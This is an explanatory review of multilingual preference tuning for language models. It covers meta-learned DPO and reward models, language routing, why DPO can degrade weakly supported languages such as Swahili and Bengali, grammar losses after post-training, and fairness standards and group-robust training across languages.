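A model with one parameter, ω, shows the difference between joint training and meta-learning. Suppose the loss is 1.5ω² in Arvan and 0.5(ω − 1)² in Belic. Joint training gives ω = 0.25, close to Arvan's best value of 0, because Arvan's loss is steeper. But a steep loss also falls quickly once training in that language begins, so meta-learning with a step size α of 0.2 gives ω = 0.57, which is closer to Belic's best value of 1. After one update in each language, the two losses add up to 0.14 from the meta-learned starting point, compared with 0.20 from the joint one.

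The program makes a trial update on one batch of pairs in a language and measures the loss on a second batch. It then adjusts the starting point to reduce the second-batch losses. In MAML-DPO, this starting point is a chat model, which adapts to a new language through ordinary DPO on as few as 100 pairs. In MAML-RLHF, it is a reward model, which adapts to the new language and then scores fresh answers from a chat model during training.

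Lin and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, using the Okapi preference data. They first trained on four Romance languages, then adapted to the target with 100 pairs. The win rates below, in percent, are against the model before any training:

| Target and method | Meta-learning first | Joint training first | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, DPO | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
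| Kannada, DPO | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| French, DPO | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| Indonesian, RLHF | 82.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Slovak, RLHF | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |

The abstract's improvement of up to 33.4 percent is the Indonesian result, 82.1 against 48.7. The improvement in Slovak was about one point. Meta-learning had a large lead over joint training in Arabic and Kannada but almost none in French, which is close to the training languages.

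With more data, MAML-DPO lost its advantage over joint training on BLOOM 7.1B but kept it on the much smaller Gemma. On BLOOM, MAML-DPO led by 1.4 to 4.6 points in French, Catalan and Romanian with 100 pairs, but joint training led by 2.3 to 2.9 points in all three with 40,000 pairs. On Gemma, MAML-DPO still led by 4.2 to 9.8 points in the same languages with 40,000 pairs.

BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after meta-learning on Romance languages, on a mixture of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This suggests that transfer does not require related languages, at least for general preferences like those in Okapi.

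These win rates may be a poor measure of answer quality. The judge was a reward model trained on the full Okapi data, whose labels come from ChatGPT's rankings of English translations, so it may fail to detect clumsy Arabic. The starting model was also a weak baseline. In one example, it answered in English when asked in Romanian for marketing strategies. The MAML-DPO model answered mostly in Romanian, but with malformed and repetitive phrases. Its answer could easily win that comparison and still be of little use to a Romanian speaker.

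### Choosing the language of training answers

Methods such as RLOO usually have the model answer each training prompt in the language of the prompt. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer in other languages as well. One example is a Japanese question about which city has Ferragamo's flagship store. The model named Rome in Japanese and English but correctly named Florence in French. Rewarding the French answer helps Japanese users only if the improvement transfers to Japanese.

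For each question, the model writes some answers in the question's own language and the rest in languages chosen by a router. The router is a table of scores for each language by topic and, where relevant, by world region. A score rises when answers in that language earn high rewards. The router picks languages at random, with probabilities set by the scores and a temperature. The temperature starts at 1.0 and falls to a minimum of 0.3, so the router tries many languages early in training and picks high-scoring ones more often later. For example, if two languages have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the first 55 percent of the time at 1.0 and 66 percent of the time at 0.3.

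The reward measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Even exact translations get different similarity scores depending on the language pair, so Guo and colleagues adjust for this before comparing answers. An answer in the wrong language gets a reward of zero. They then update the model with GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares several fresh answers to the same prompt.

The training set had 4,885 examples in 14 languages. The results are average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and regional questions, so they can't be compared with win rates:

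| Model | Before training | GRPO, question's language only | GRPO with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.36 | 22.18 | 22.29 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.64 | 30.42 | 32.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.80 | 46.67 | 46.89 |

Only Qwen clearly benefited from routing, and only in the training languages, where it averaged 37.94, compared with 35.09 for ordinary GRPO. In languages not used in training, it scored 19.08 with routing and 19.44 without. The largest improvement was in mathematics, while the score on Global-MMLU-Lite, one of the two knowledge tests, fell slightly below its level before training.

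A learned router may not be necessary. When Guo and colleagues fixed the mixture at 75 percent English and 25 percent the question's language, Qwen scored 31.89, almost as high as with the router. Choosing the other languages uniformly at random gave 31.36.

Part of Qwen's advantage may come from training before the router was used, when the team taught the model to answer in a requested language using another model's responses to 420 prompts. This step alone raised the average from 28.64 to 30.39. Without it, routing scored 30.44, almost the same as ordinary GRPO at 30.42. The ordinary GRPO model apparently skipped this step, so the comparison in the table favors routing. Running GRPO after the same preparation would show how much the choice of language adds.

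## Why preference tuning can make a weakly supported language worse

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues reported the clearest case so far of preference tuning that helps some languages and harms others. With the same number of preference pairs in every language, DPO improved answers in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but made them worse in Swahili and Bengali. The pattern appeared with three base models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but its cause is much less certain.

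### Losses in Swahili and Bengali

Lee and colleagues took 3,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had a version of GPT-5 translate them into five languages. They trained on 90 percent of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each tuned model learned from the pairs in one target language and from the English originals. The same version of GPT-5 then compared its answers to 805 translated AlpacaEval prompts with those of the instruction-tuned starting model. These are the raw win rates after DPO, in percent:

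| Base model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58.5 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |

Ties appear to count as half a win, so 50 percent means no change. On that basis, Mistral's win-minus-loss margins are about +12 points in Chinese, −45 in Swahili and −51 in Bengali. In the two largest runs of the 23-language experiment, the only loss was 10.5 points in Spanish, which could be due to chance. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points, so chance could explain Llama-3's result in Swahili and Mistral's in Korean, which are both close to 50 percent, but not the other 13 results.

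English usually improved in the same runs, so the training had not simply made the models worse overall. Mistral's English win rate was 54.9 percent after training with the Swahili pairs and 55.5 percent with the Bengali pairs, and Llama-3's was about 58 percent in both. Mistral's Bengali run may be an exception, because its English win rate drops to 47.7 percent with length control.

### A lower loss with a less likely chosen answer

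Lee and colleagues argue that preference tuning can make a model worse in a language it handles poorly because the model changes too erratically during training. They also warn that a tuning method can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers by making the rejected one less likely, without making the chosen one more likely.

This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability ratios. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt each start with a probability of 2 percent, and β is 0.1, as in these runs. The table shows two possible results of training.

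| | Before tuning | Chosen answer rises | Chosen answer falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Rejected answer | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| All other answers | 96% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In both cases, the chosen answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss is identical. But in the last column, the model has become less likely to give the chosen answer, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

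In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely. In a larger test, they used DPO to train a Llama-3 chat model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

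The effect also reaches prompts outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test data after DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that when both become less likely, probability shifts to answers unlike those in the training data. For a Chinese prompt, most of those answers are probably still readable Chinese. In a model that is weak in Swahili, probability may shift to broken Swahili or English instead, which would make the same displacement more harmful. This comparison between languages is an inference, because the *Unintentional Unalignment* experiments described here were all in English.

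There is a second reason to expect trouble in a weakly supported language. Razin and colleagues find that displacement is worst when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. They add up the model's internal vectors over each answer, giving h₊ for the chosen answer and h₋ for the rejected one, and compute

similarity = h₊ · h₋ − h₊ · h₊

Suppose the chosen answer's vector h₊ is (2, 1). A rejected answer with the vector (1, 2) has a score of 4 − 5 = −1. A rejected answer with the vector (2.2, 1.1), which points the same way as h₊, has a score of 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, and lowering its probability is more likely to lower the chosen answer's probability too. A model with weak Swahili might represent a good and a bad Swahili answer almost identically. Anyone with the model and the translated pairs could check this by computing the score in each language.

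However, the measurements by Lee and colleagues fit this explanation poorly. For Llama-3, the likelihood of the chosen answers in the test pairs stayed close to the starting model's after DPO, neither rising nor clearly falling. They describe this as the general pattern across languages, including those in which DPO worked well. The lack of a rise therefore can't by itself explain why Bengali got worse and Korean got better.

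The DPO runs' training settings may explain why the likelihood held steady. An appendix lists the same weighting factor for them as for the paper's proposed method, which combines a preference loss with a term that directly rewards making the chosen answer more likely. The DPO runs therefore seem to have included that term. If so, they had some protection against displacement and still did badly in Swahili and Bengali.

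### Translation, the judge and the starting model

GPT-5 probably translates into Chinese better than into Swahili. Translation errors can make the chosen answer worse than the rejected one or blur the difference between them, and training on such pairs would teach the model the wrong preference. But translation can't explain the 20-point range in the three base models' win rates, from 27.3 to 47.0 percent, because all three were trained on the same Swahili pairs. The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose also used these translations, and it raised Llama-3 well above its starting model in Swahili. The pairs must therefore have contained some useful information, although that method could also draw on the English versions of the answers.

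A weak judge is an even less likely explanation for the largest losses. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50 percent. A judge with random errors could produce Mistral's 51-point loss in Bengali only if it were right at least 75 percent of the time, even if the tuned model had truly lost every comparison. A bias toward GPT-5's own phrasing would, if anything, favor a model tuned on GPT-5's translations. The judge would have to penalize something particular about the tuned answers, such as a habit of replying in English, which its instructions told it to penalize and which would be a real failure for a Swahili speaker.

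The smaller losses are more doubtful. Lee and colleagues also scored the models' answers with Skywork, the English-trained reward model that Zhang and colleagues used. In Swahili, Mistral's average Skywork score fell from −0.67 to −1.52 after DPO, consistent with the judge's results. Llama-2's score hardly changed, from −2.90 to −2.96, though its win rate under the judge was only 38.1 percent. Llama-3's score rose from −0.49 to −0.21, while the judge's results slightly favored the starting model. Neither measure is clearly right, and the Skywork scores probably came from the held-out prompts instead of AlpacaEval. There are no Skywork scores for Bengali.

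An earlier paper from the same group makes the reversal look less like a general rule. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, also compared DPO with instruction tuning alone, and introduced a variant called CLO. The variant trains a model to prefer an answer in the language of the prompt to the same answer in another language. The 2026 paper tested CLO again, so both methods have two sets of Swahili win rates:

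| Base model | DPO, 2025 | DPO, 2026 | CLO, 2025 | CLO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 64.1 | 38.1 | 65.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.4 | 47.0 | 83.0 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 35.4 |

Only Mistral lost under DPO in both years. The 2025 DPO results for Yoruba, which the 2026 paper does not cover, ranged from 43.5 to 52.4 percent across five base models.

The two experiments differed a lot. The 2025 one used 6,400 English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. It translated them with M2M100, a translation model that is older and much smaller than GPT-5, and used GPT-4o as the judge. If poor translation were the main cause of the losses, the 2025 results should have been the worse of the two.

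The training pairs also differed. In 2025, even the DPO runs used pairs in which the rejected answer was the same text in the wrong language. The team had noticed that Llama-3's chat model could understand a Swahili question and still reply in English. DPO may have won in Swahili mainly by correcting this, whereas in 2026 it trained the model to prefer a better Swahili answer over a worse one. This difference can't fully explain the results, because CLO again used English answers as the rejected ones in 2026 and still lost. The 2026 starting models may have answered in Swahili more reliably, which would have left CLO less to correct.

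Another possible cause is that the models in the 2026 experiment were trained only on answers that other models had written, both in the original English and in GPT-5's translations. EuroLLM improved in Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish when Zhang and colleagues used DPO on its own answers. They also trained it to reproduce answers from an existing instruction dataset, in the original English and in translations into six other languages. Its benchmark scores fell by 3.8 to 9.9 points in all seven languages. The English score fell by 3.9 points even though the English answers were not translated, so translation was not the only problem.

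Evidence from native speakers supports this. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tuned a model for Norwegian Bokmål on answers it generated during training. Native speakers preferred it to a model trained on machine-translated answers. The preferred model's training did not depend on a reward model fluent in Norwegian. A direct test in Swahili would tune the same starting model on the same prompts, once with translated pairs and once with pairs of the model's own answers.

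### Ranking four answers by quality and language

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). For each Swahili prompt, it ranks four answers and gives each a value:

1. The chosen answer in Swahili, with a value of 9.
2. The chosen answer in English, with a value of 7.
3. The rejected answer in Swahili, with a value of 5.
4. The rejected answer in English, with a value of 4.

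A good English answer ranks above a bad Swahili one because the team had found that models learn which language to use more easily than what makes an answer good. The model already handles English preferences well, and these are supposed to help it judge the Swahili answers.

Each answer has the score that DPO uses, s = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)]. For every pair in which answer i should rank above answer j, the training loss includes

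weight × log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the DPO loss for two answers multiplied by a weight. The weight is the difference between their values times

1 / log₂(1 + d) − 1 / log₂(2 + d)

where d is the number of places between them in the model's current ranking. If the model ranks all four correctly, the two Swahili answers are two places apart and their comparison has a weight of 4 × 0.13 = 0.52. If the rejected Swahili answer moves up to second place, the weight rises to 4 × 0.37 = 1.48, so training pushes harder to separate them.

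Lee and colleagues chose the values so that quality would matter more than language, but the distance factor partly undoes this. When the ranking is correct, the comparison between the chosen Swahili and chosen English answers has a weight of 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, more than the 0.52 for the two Swahili answers. A stronger emphasis on language may even help in Swahili. With values of 9, 5, 7 and 4, which put the chosen English answer below the rejected Swahili one, Llama-3's win rate in Swahili was 67.1 percent instead of 62.2. Its win rates in the other four languages were lower than with the original values.

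CRPO also adds the likelihood term, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the ranking term. The likelihood term is the negative logarithm of the chosen Swahili answer's probability, so it distinguishes the two cases that DPO could not. If the DPO loss replaces the ranking term in the earlier example, the combined loss starts at 3.27. It drops to 2.69 if the chosen answer's probability rises to 4 percent and increases to 3.80 if that probability falls to 1 percent.

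| Base model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38.1 | 43.7 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 47.0 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 52.0 | 24.6 | 48.6 |

CRPO clearly beat the starting model only with Llama-3. With Mistral, it recovered most of the losses, but win rates were indistinguishable from 50 percent. Llama-2 still lost in both languages, as it did with every method compared, and in Bengali CRPO was hardly better than DPO. This is probably because CRPO helps a model use what it has already learned of a language but can't supply what pretraining left out. CRPO also takes more computing power, because the model processes four answers at each step.

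The likelihood term probably didn't make the difference, if the DPO runs had it too. Ranking several answers isn't enough by itself either. Lee and colleagues also tried PRO, an older ranking method that compares each answer with all those ranked below it and also includes a likelihood term. With PRO, Llama-3's win rate fell to 11.4 percent in Swahili and 25.0 percent in Chinese. The PRO models usually still answered in the right language, but their answers were poor. When CRPO gave every comparison the same weight, its results got worse and the model tended to revert to English. The weights therefore seem to matter, though PRO's failure in Chinese suggests it may just have needed different training settings.

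### The choice of rejected answers in African languages

*Unintentional Unalignment* suggests changing the data instead of the loss. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar preserved the Llama-3 chat model's refusals better than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. In an experiment on ten African languages, researchers also found that whether DPO helps can depend on which rejected answers are used.

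Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, trained models to teach ten languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Zulu, to English speakers. They built lessons from dictionary entries, with about 3,000 preference pairs per language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers and smaller models wrote the rejected ones. The scores below are ChrF++ averages over the ten languages. ChrF++ measures, from 0 to 100, how much an answer's characters and words overlap with those of a reference answer.

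| Training of Llama-3 8B | Source of rejected answers | ChrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.5 |
| DPO only | Llama-3.1 8B | 21.3 |
| DPO only | Gemma 2 2B | 29.6 |
| Instruction tuning only | | 28.5 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | Gemma 2 2B | 30.0 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | the model being tuned | 25.5 |

DPO alone lowered the score in all ten languages when the rejected answers came from Llama-3.1, a close relative of the model being tuned, and raised it in all ten when they came from Gemma. After instruction tuning, DPO with the model's own answers as the rejected ones erased the earlier improvement. Belay and colleagues think the model is too weak in these languages to produce useful rejected answers. The results also fit the idea that DPO does damage when it lowers the probability of text the model would normally write and the chosen answer comes from another source. In the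 EuroLLM experiment, the model wrote both answers, so it could already produce a good one.

Belay and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning must come before DPO, because DPO teaches preferences and not knowledge. In their main results, DPO alone raised Llama-3 only from 25.5 to 25.9. But those runs set β to 0.5 and also changed the batch size and number of passes. With β at 0.1 and rejected answers from Gemma, DPO alone did better than instruction tuning alone. Instruction tuning also doesn't guarantee that DPO will help, since the models that lost in Swahili and Bengali in the 2026 experiment had all been instruction-tuned.

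These scores are weak evidence of how well the models write Swahili or Zulu, since the lessons are in English. ChrF++ also gives higher scores to text worded like Gemini's, and no judge compared the models trained with DPO alone.

### Grammar before and after post-training

Damage to a weakly supported language can also show up in a model's grammar. Chen and Jumelet tested six model families before and after post-training, which includes instruction and preference tuning. Their benchmark has 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair differ in one word form, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

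The table averages the largest model from each family. The last column divides the loss by the accuracy above 50 percent before post-training.

| Tier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| High | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Mid | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or zero | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

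The languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points but the largest share of their above-chance score. A language that starts at 65 percent is only 15 points above chance, so a small drop can remove much of the model's grammatical ability in that language. Chen and Jumelet calculate the share separately for each language, leaving out those at or below chance. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the average share lost rises from 7.1 percent in the top tier to 20.6 percent in the bottom one.

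The results for individual sentences support the normalized ranking. The largest Gemma 4 model lost 8.0 percent of the pairs it had previously got right in the top tier and 25.4 percent in the bottom tier. Some of those earlier correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easily lost. But in every family, even among pairs where the base models had been equally confident, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top tier.

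Preference tuning is only one possible cause. None of the developers has disclosed its full post-training procedure, and the test sentences were presented as plain text before post-training but inside a chat template afterwards. The benchmark also covers only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, so a model can score worse on it and still write more helpful answers.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests made its answers less correct and less fluent, especially in low-resource languages. In 70-billion-parameter models, fluency mostly improved but correctness usually declined, again most in low-resource languages. Training on a balanced mixture of languages kept correctness in low-resource languages more stable than training on English alone.

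The size of the grammar loss varies greatly between developers. The largest Gemma 4 model lost 30.9 percent of its above-chance accuracy, averaged over languages, while Tiny Aya, with about a tenth as many parameters, lost 1.4 percent. Gemma's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 74.6 percent after post-training and Tiny Aya's from 76.7 to 76.1 percent, which left the two almost level.

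## What fairness between languages would require

When preference tuning helps most languages and harms a few, the developer has to decide whether to release the tuned model. That decision needs a standard of fairness, and reasonable standards can favor different models. Most of these standards also depend on how good the answers are in each language, which win rates don't measure.

### Six standards applied to two models

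Suppose a developer tunes one starting model in two ways, producing models A and B. Speakers of four invented languages grade the answers from 1 to 5, and a grade means the same thing in every language. In this example, a gain is the change in a language's average grade, not a win-minus-loss margin.

| Language | Speakers | Before tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenric | 20 million | 4.2 | 4.6 (+0.4) | 4.3 (+0.1) |
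| Galdi | 10 million | 3.6 | 4.0 (+0.4) | 3.8 (+0.2) |
| Hoshan | 60 million | 3.1 | 2.9 (−0.2) | 3.2 (+0.1) |
| Irrin | 10 million | 2.0 | 2.8 (+0.8) | 2.2 (+0.2) |

Six standards split evenly between the two models:

| Standard | Measure | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average gain | mean of the four gains | +0.35 | +0.15 | A |
| No language made worse | every gain is zero or more | fails in Hoshan | passes | B |
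| Highest gain for the worst-off language | gain in the language with the lowest grade before tuning | +0.8 | +0.2 | A |
| Equal gains | largest gain minus smallest gain | 1.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Equal quality | highest grade minus lowest grade after tuning | 1.8 | 2.1 | A |
| Minimum adequate quality | languages with a grade of at least 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

Small changes in a standard's wording can reverse the choice of model. If "worst-off" means the language that gains least, instead of the one that starts lowest, the third standard favors B. If every language must reach a strict minimum of 3, both models fail because of Irrin. The minimum also doesn't count model A's large improvement in Irrin, because the answers there are still below 3, while a loss of only 0.2 points makes Hoshan fail.

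With only win rates, a developer can directly check just one of the six standards, by looking for languages with a negative margin. Some of those apparent losses may be due to chance.

The standards don't always conflict. In the 23-language experiment, RLOO had a higher average gain than DPO, no measured losses and a smaller range of gains. A developer choosing between those two runs would not have needed to decide which standard matters most.

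### Weighting languages by speakers

The average gain in the table treats Irrin's 10 million speakers and Hoshan's 60 million as equals. If each language instead counts in proportion to its speakers, the average is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

for model A and 0.12 for model B, so the choice changes from A to B. The minimum standard favors B more strongly too. Model B gives adequate answers to 90 percent of speakers and model A to 30 percent. The starting model already reached 90 percent.

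A company may prefer to weight languages by its current users. If 80 percent of them write in Fenric, 15 percent in Galdi, 4 percent in Hoshan and 1 percent in Irrin, model A leads by 0.38 to 0.12. But usage depends partly on quality. People who get poor answers in Hoshan will write in another language or stop using the assistant, which lowers Hoshan's weight and gives the company less reason to improve it. Weighting by number of speakers avoids this problem, although the totals depend on whether they include second-language speakers, who can often use another language instead.

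Standards that protect every language do so regardless of how many people speak it. If no language may get worse, a small decline in a language with 10,000 speakers could block a model that helps a billion people. Few developers would accept that, but a rule based only on the number of people helped would let them neglect small languages indefinitely.

### The argument from a higher average

Developers who report an average win rate seldom say why a higher average justifies releasing the tuned model. The argument would need something like these premises:

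1. Averaged over languages, the tuned model gives better answers than the starting model.
2. A gain for speakers of one language makes up for an equal loss for speakers of another.
3. The developer has to give everyone the same model.
4. The developer should release the model that does the most good overall.

The evidence for Premise 1 usually comes from the languages that the developer tested. If a model gains 10 points in 20 tested languages and loses 15 in 20 untested ones, the average across all 40 is a loss of 2.5 points. Untested languages tend to be those with little data, where losses are more likely. Nobody can test every language thoroughly, but a rough test would catch the worst cases. Fifty prompts would normally be enough to detect a loss of 45 points, the size of Mistral's loss in Swahili in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

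The trouble with premise 2 is that someone who reads only Hoshan gets nothing from better answers in Fenric. Losses would even out over many releases, leaving each language ahead, if they fell on different languages each time. But the results in Swahili and Bengali, and the grammar losses in languages with little text, suggest that the same languages are repeatedly at risk. Some bilingual users can switch to a language the model handles well, but they then have to ask about a medical or legal problem in their second language.

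Premise 3 is often false. A developer could give model B to Hoshan speakers and model A to everyone else. The average gain would then be 0.425, higher than with either model alone, and no language would get worse. The obvious objection is that hosting and testing two models costs more. Limited resources are a good reason for smaller gains in some languages, but a weaker reason for giving Hoshan speakers a model known to be worse for them when the old one already exists.

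The best defense of premise 4 is that applying its rivals may only hurt the languages that do well. A developer could make quality more equal by giving Fenric speakers worse answers, which would help nobody. This is a serious problem for the two equality standards, but not for the rule against losses or the minimum standard, since worse answers in Fenric wouldn't help a developer meet either one.

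Improving a model's weaker languages may not make its stronger ones much worse. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding other languages to post-training data generally improved performance, including in English. It found little sign that training on up to ten languages hurt performance in models above one billion parameters. Machine-translated data was enough to produce gains. The paper's recommendations concern post-training in general, so preference tuning could behave differently, and large assistants serve far more than ten languages.

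A higher average across languages is a reasonable basis for choosing the tuned model in languages where tests show a gain. But it doesn't justify imposing that model on speakers of a language where tests show a clear loss, unless keeping the old model for them would be impractical.

### Differences within a language

A model can meet a standard in every language and still leave out some speakers. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, point out that DPO struggles to represent the distribution of preferences within a group. If 60 percent of Hoshan speakers like formal answers and 40 percent like informal ones, training on pooled pairs pushes the model toward formality for everyone, and the win rate rises because the majority is satisfied. Yao and colleagues instead estimate how common different beliefs are in the group and train the model to give answers that fit each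 belief.

Dialects create a similar problem. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested chat models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and earlier stages of the same models. In one test, models had to name the secret word in a word-guessing game after reading a transcript of American, Indian or Nigerian English speakers playing it. Before any tuning, accuracy was about 5 percent for Llama and 8 percent for Mistral, with little difference among the three varieties of English.

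Instruction tuning then raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 percent to as much as 17.1 percent. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, although it produced a further significant gain for American English in one model, Zephyr. No group lost accuracy, so the outcome meets the rule against losses but not the standard of equal gains. A per-language win rate would not show the gap, because all three groups count as English speakers.

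Ryan and colleagues also tested reading comprehension and question answering in nine languages. Scores improved in most of them, even though the developers had meant to build English assistants. The exception was Bengali, whose question-answering scores fell in all four finished chat models, by 0.8 to 12.7 percent. The instruction data is a likely explanation. About 13.1 percent of the data for one model, Tülu, was in languages other than English, mostly by accident, but only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's data was 99.9 percent English with no Bengali, and its scores fell significantly in six of the nine languages. Because Ryan and colleagues compared released models instead of training their own, they can't rule out other causes.

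Tuning can also improve a model's answers while moving them away from its users' views. On survey questions, the untuned Llama 2's agreement with Nigerian respondents was 2.5 points higher than its agreement with American ones. After tuning, its agreement with Americans was 3.5 points higher. Agreement also shifted toward the United States relative to Jordan and China, but not relative to Germany or Australia.

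A biased reward model did not clearly cause such shifts. The reward model behind Starling, another of the four assistants, rated 99.4 percent of other countries below the United States on questions such as which country has the best flag. But Starling itself didn't pick up these preferences, probably because its preference tuning included few such questions.

Later work has found other losses that averages can hide. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) studies post-training in a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. According to the paper, benchmark scores can rise while the model gets worse at something users still need, such as replying in their own language. The paper also examines how far these losses depend on what the reward covers.

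All of this evidence comes from testing models, and neither study followed Bengali or Nigerian English speakers to see whether they noticed the difference, changed language or stopped using the assistant. Ryan and colleagues also question whether better support for a language always benefits its speakers, since others can use the improved models for surveillance or harassment.

### Training for the worst group

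Instead of applying a fairness standard after training, a developer can build one into the loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

robust loss = maximum over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the DPO loss in group g. They rewrite this as a contest between the model and a set of weights α(g), which are never negative and add up to 1:

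minimize over models, maximize over weights: Σ α(g) · L(g)

For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the two forms are equivalent. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also the name of the unrelated algorithm that Guo and colleagues used for routing languages.)

The algorithm moves the weights gradually. It draws one preference pair at random, computes the loss ℓ on it, and updates the weight of that pair's group:

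α(g) ← α(g) · exp( η · ℓ · N / N(g) )

It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N(g) is the number in the group. The ratio N / N(g) compensates for the algorithm drawing fewer pairs from small groups. Finally, the algorithm updates the model with an ordinary DPO step on the pair, multiplied by α(g) · N / N(g).

The invented languages Arvan, Belic and Corish show the effect. Their losses after tuning were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. If the weights start at one third each, η is 1, and each update uses the average loss of every language, the weights after one update are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41. If the losses stayed the same, five updates would bring the weights to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, and the model would learn mostly from Corish. In real training, the Corish loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

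This objective is closer to raising the smallest gain than to helping the language that started with the worst answers. The DPO loss starts at the same value in every language, so a high loss means the model has learned little from that language's preference pairs, even if its answers there were already good.

Wrong labels cause a more practical problem. With labels from the reward model URM, a model that can't tell which ones are wrong can't get its average loss below about 0.65 in Hebrew or 0.50 in Spanish. A robust algorithm would keep adding weight to Hebrew, where there is nothing left to learn, and would let the Spanish loss rise to about 0.65. This unintended result would make Spanish worse without improving Hebrew, an objection that equality standards also face.

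Ramesh and colleagues tested the robust method on artificial data and on survey opinions. The artificial data had two groups that differed in size, preferences or both. Over 20 runs, the robust method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. Giving more weight to the smaller group worked almost as well when only the sizes differed, but not when the preferences differed too.

For the survey test, the researchers used answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma 2B to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version lowered the highest loss among the five countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and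 equally difficult, and that it may lower average performance. They suggest a setting that balances worst-case performance against average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

No published experiment appears to have used languages as the groups in robust preference tuning, although the method would suit them well. It requires the model to know which group a prompt comes from, and the language of the prompt already reveals that. Related work comes close in different ways:

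- The meta-learning of Lin and colleagues minimizes an average over languages, not the worst case.
- Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend the worst-group objective to allow for shifts in prompts and mistaken labels within each group. In their analysis, the bound on the error depends on the smallest group, and halving it takes about 16 times as much data there.
- *XDoGE* (2025) learns how heavily to weight each language, but in pretraining.
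- *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty.

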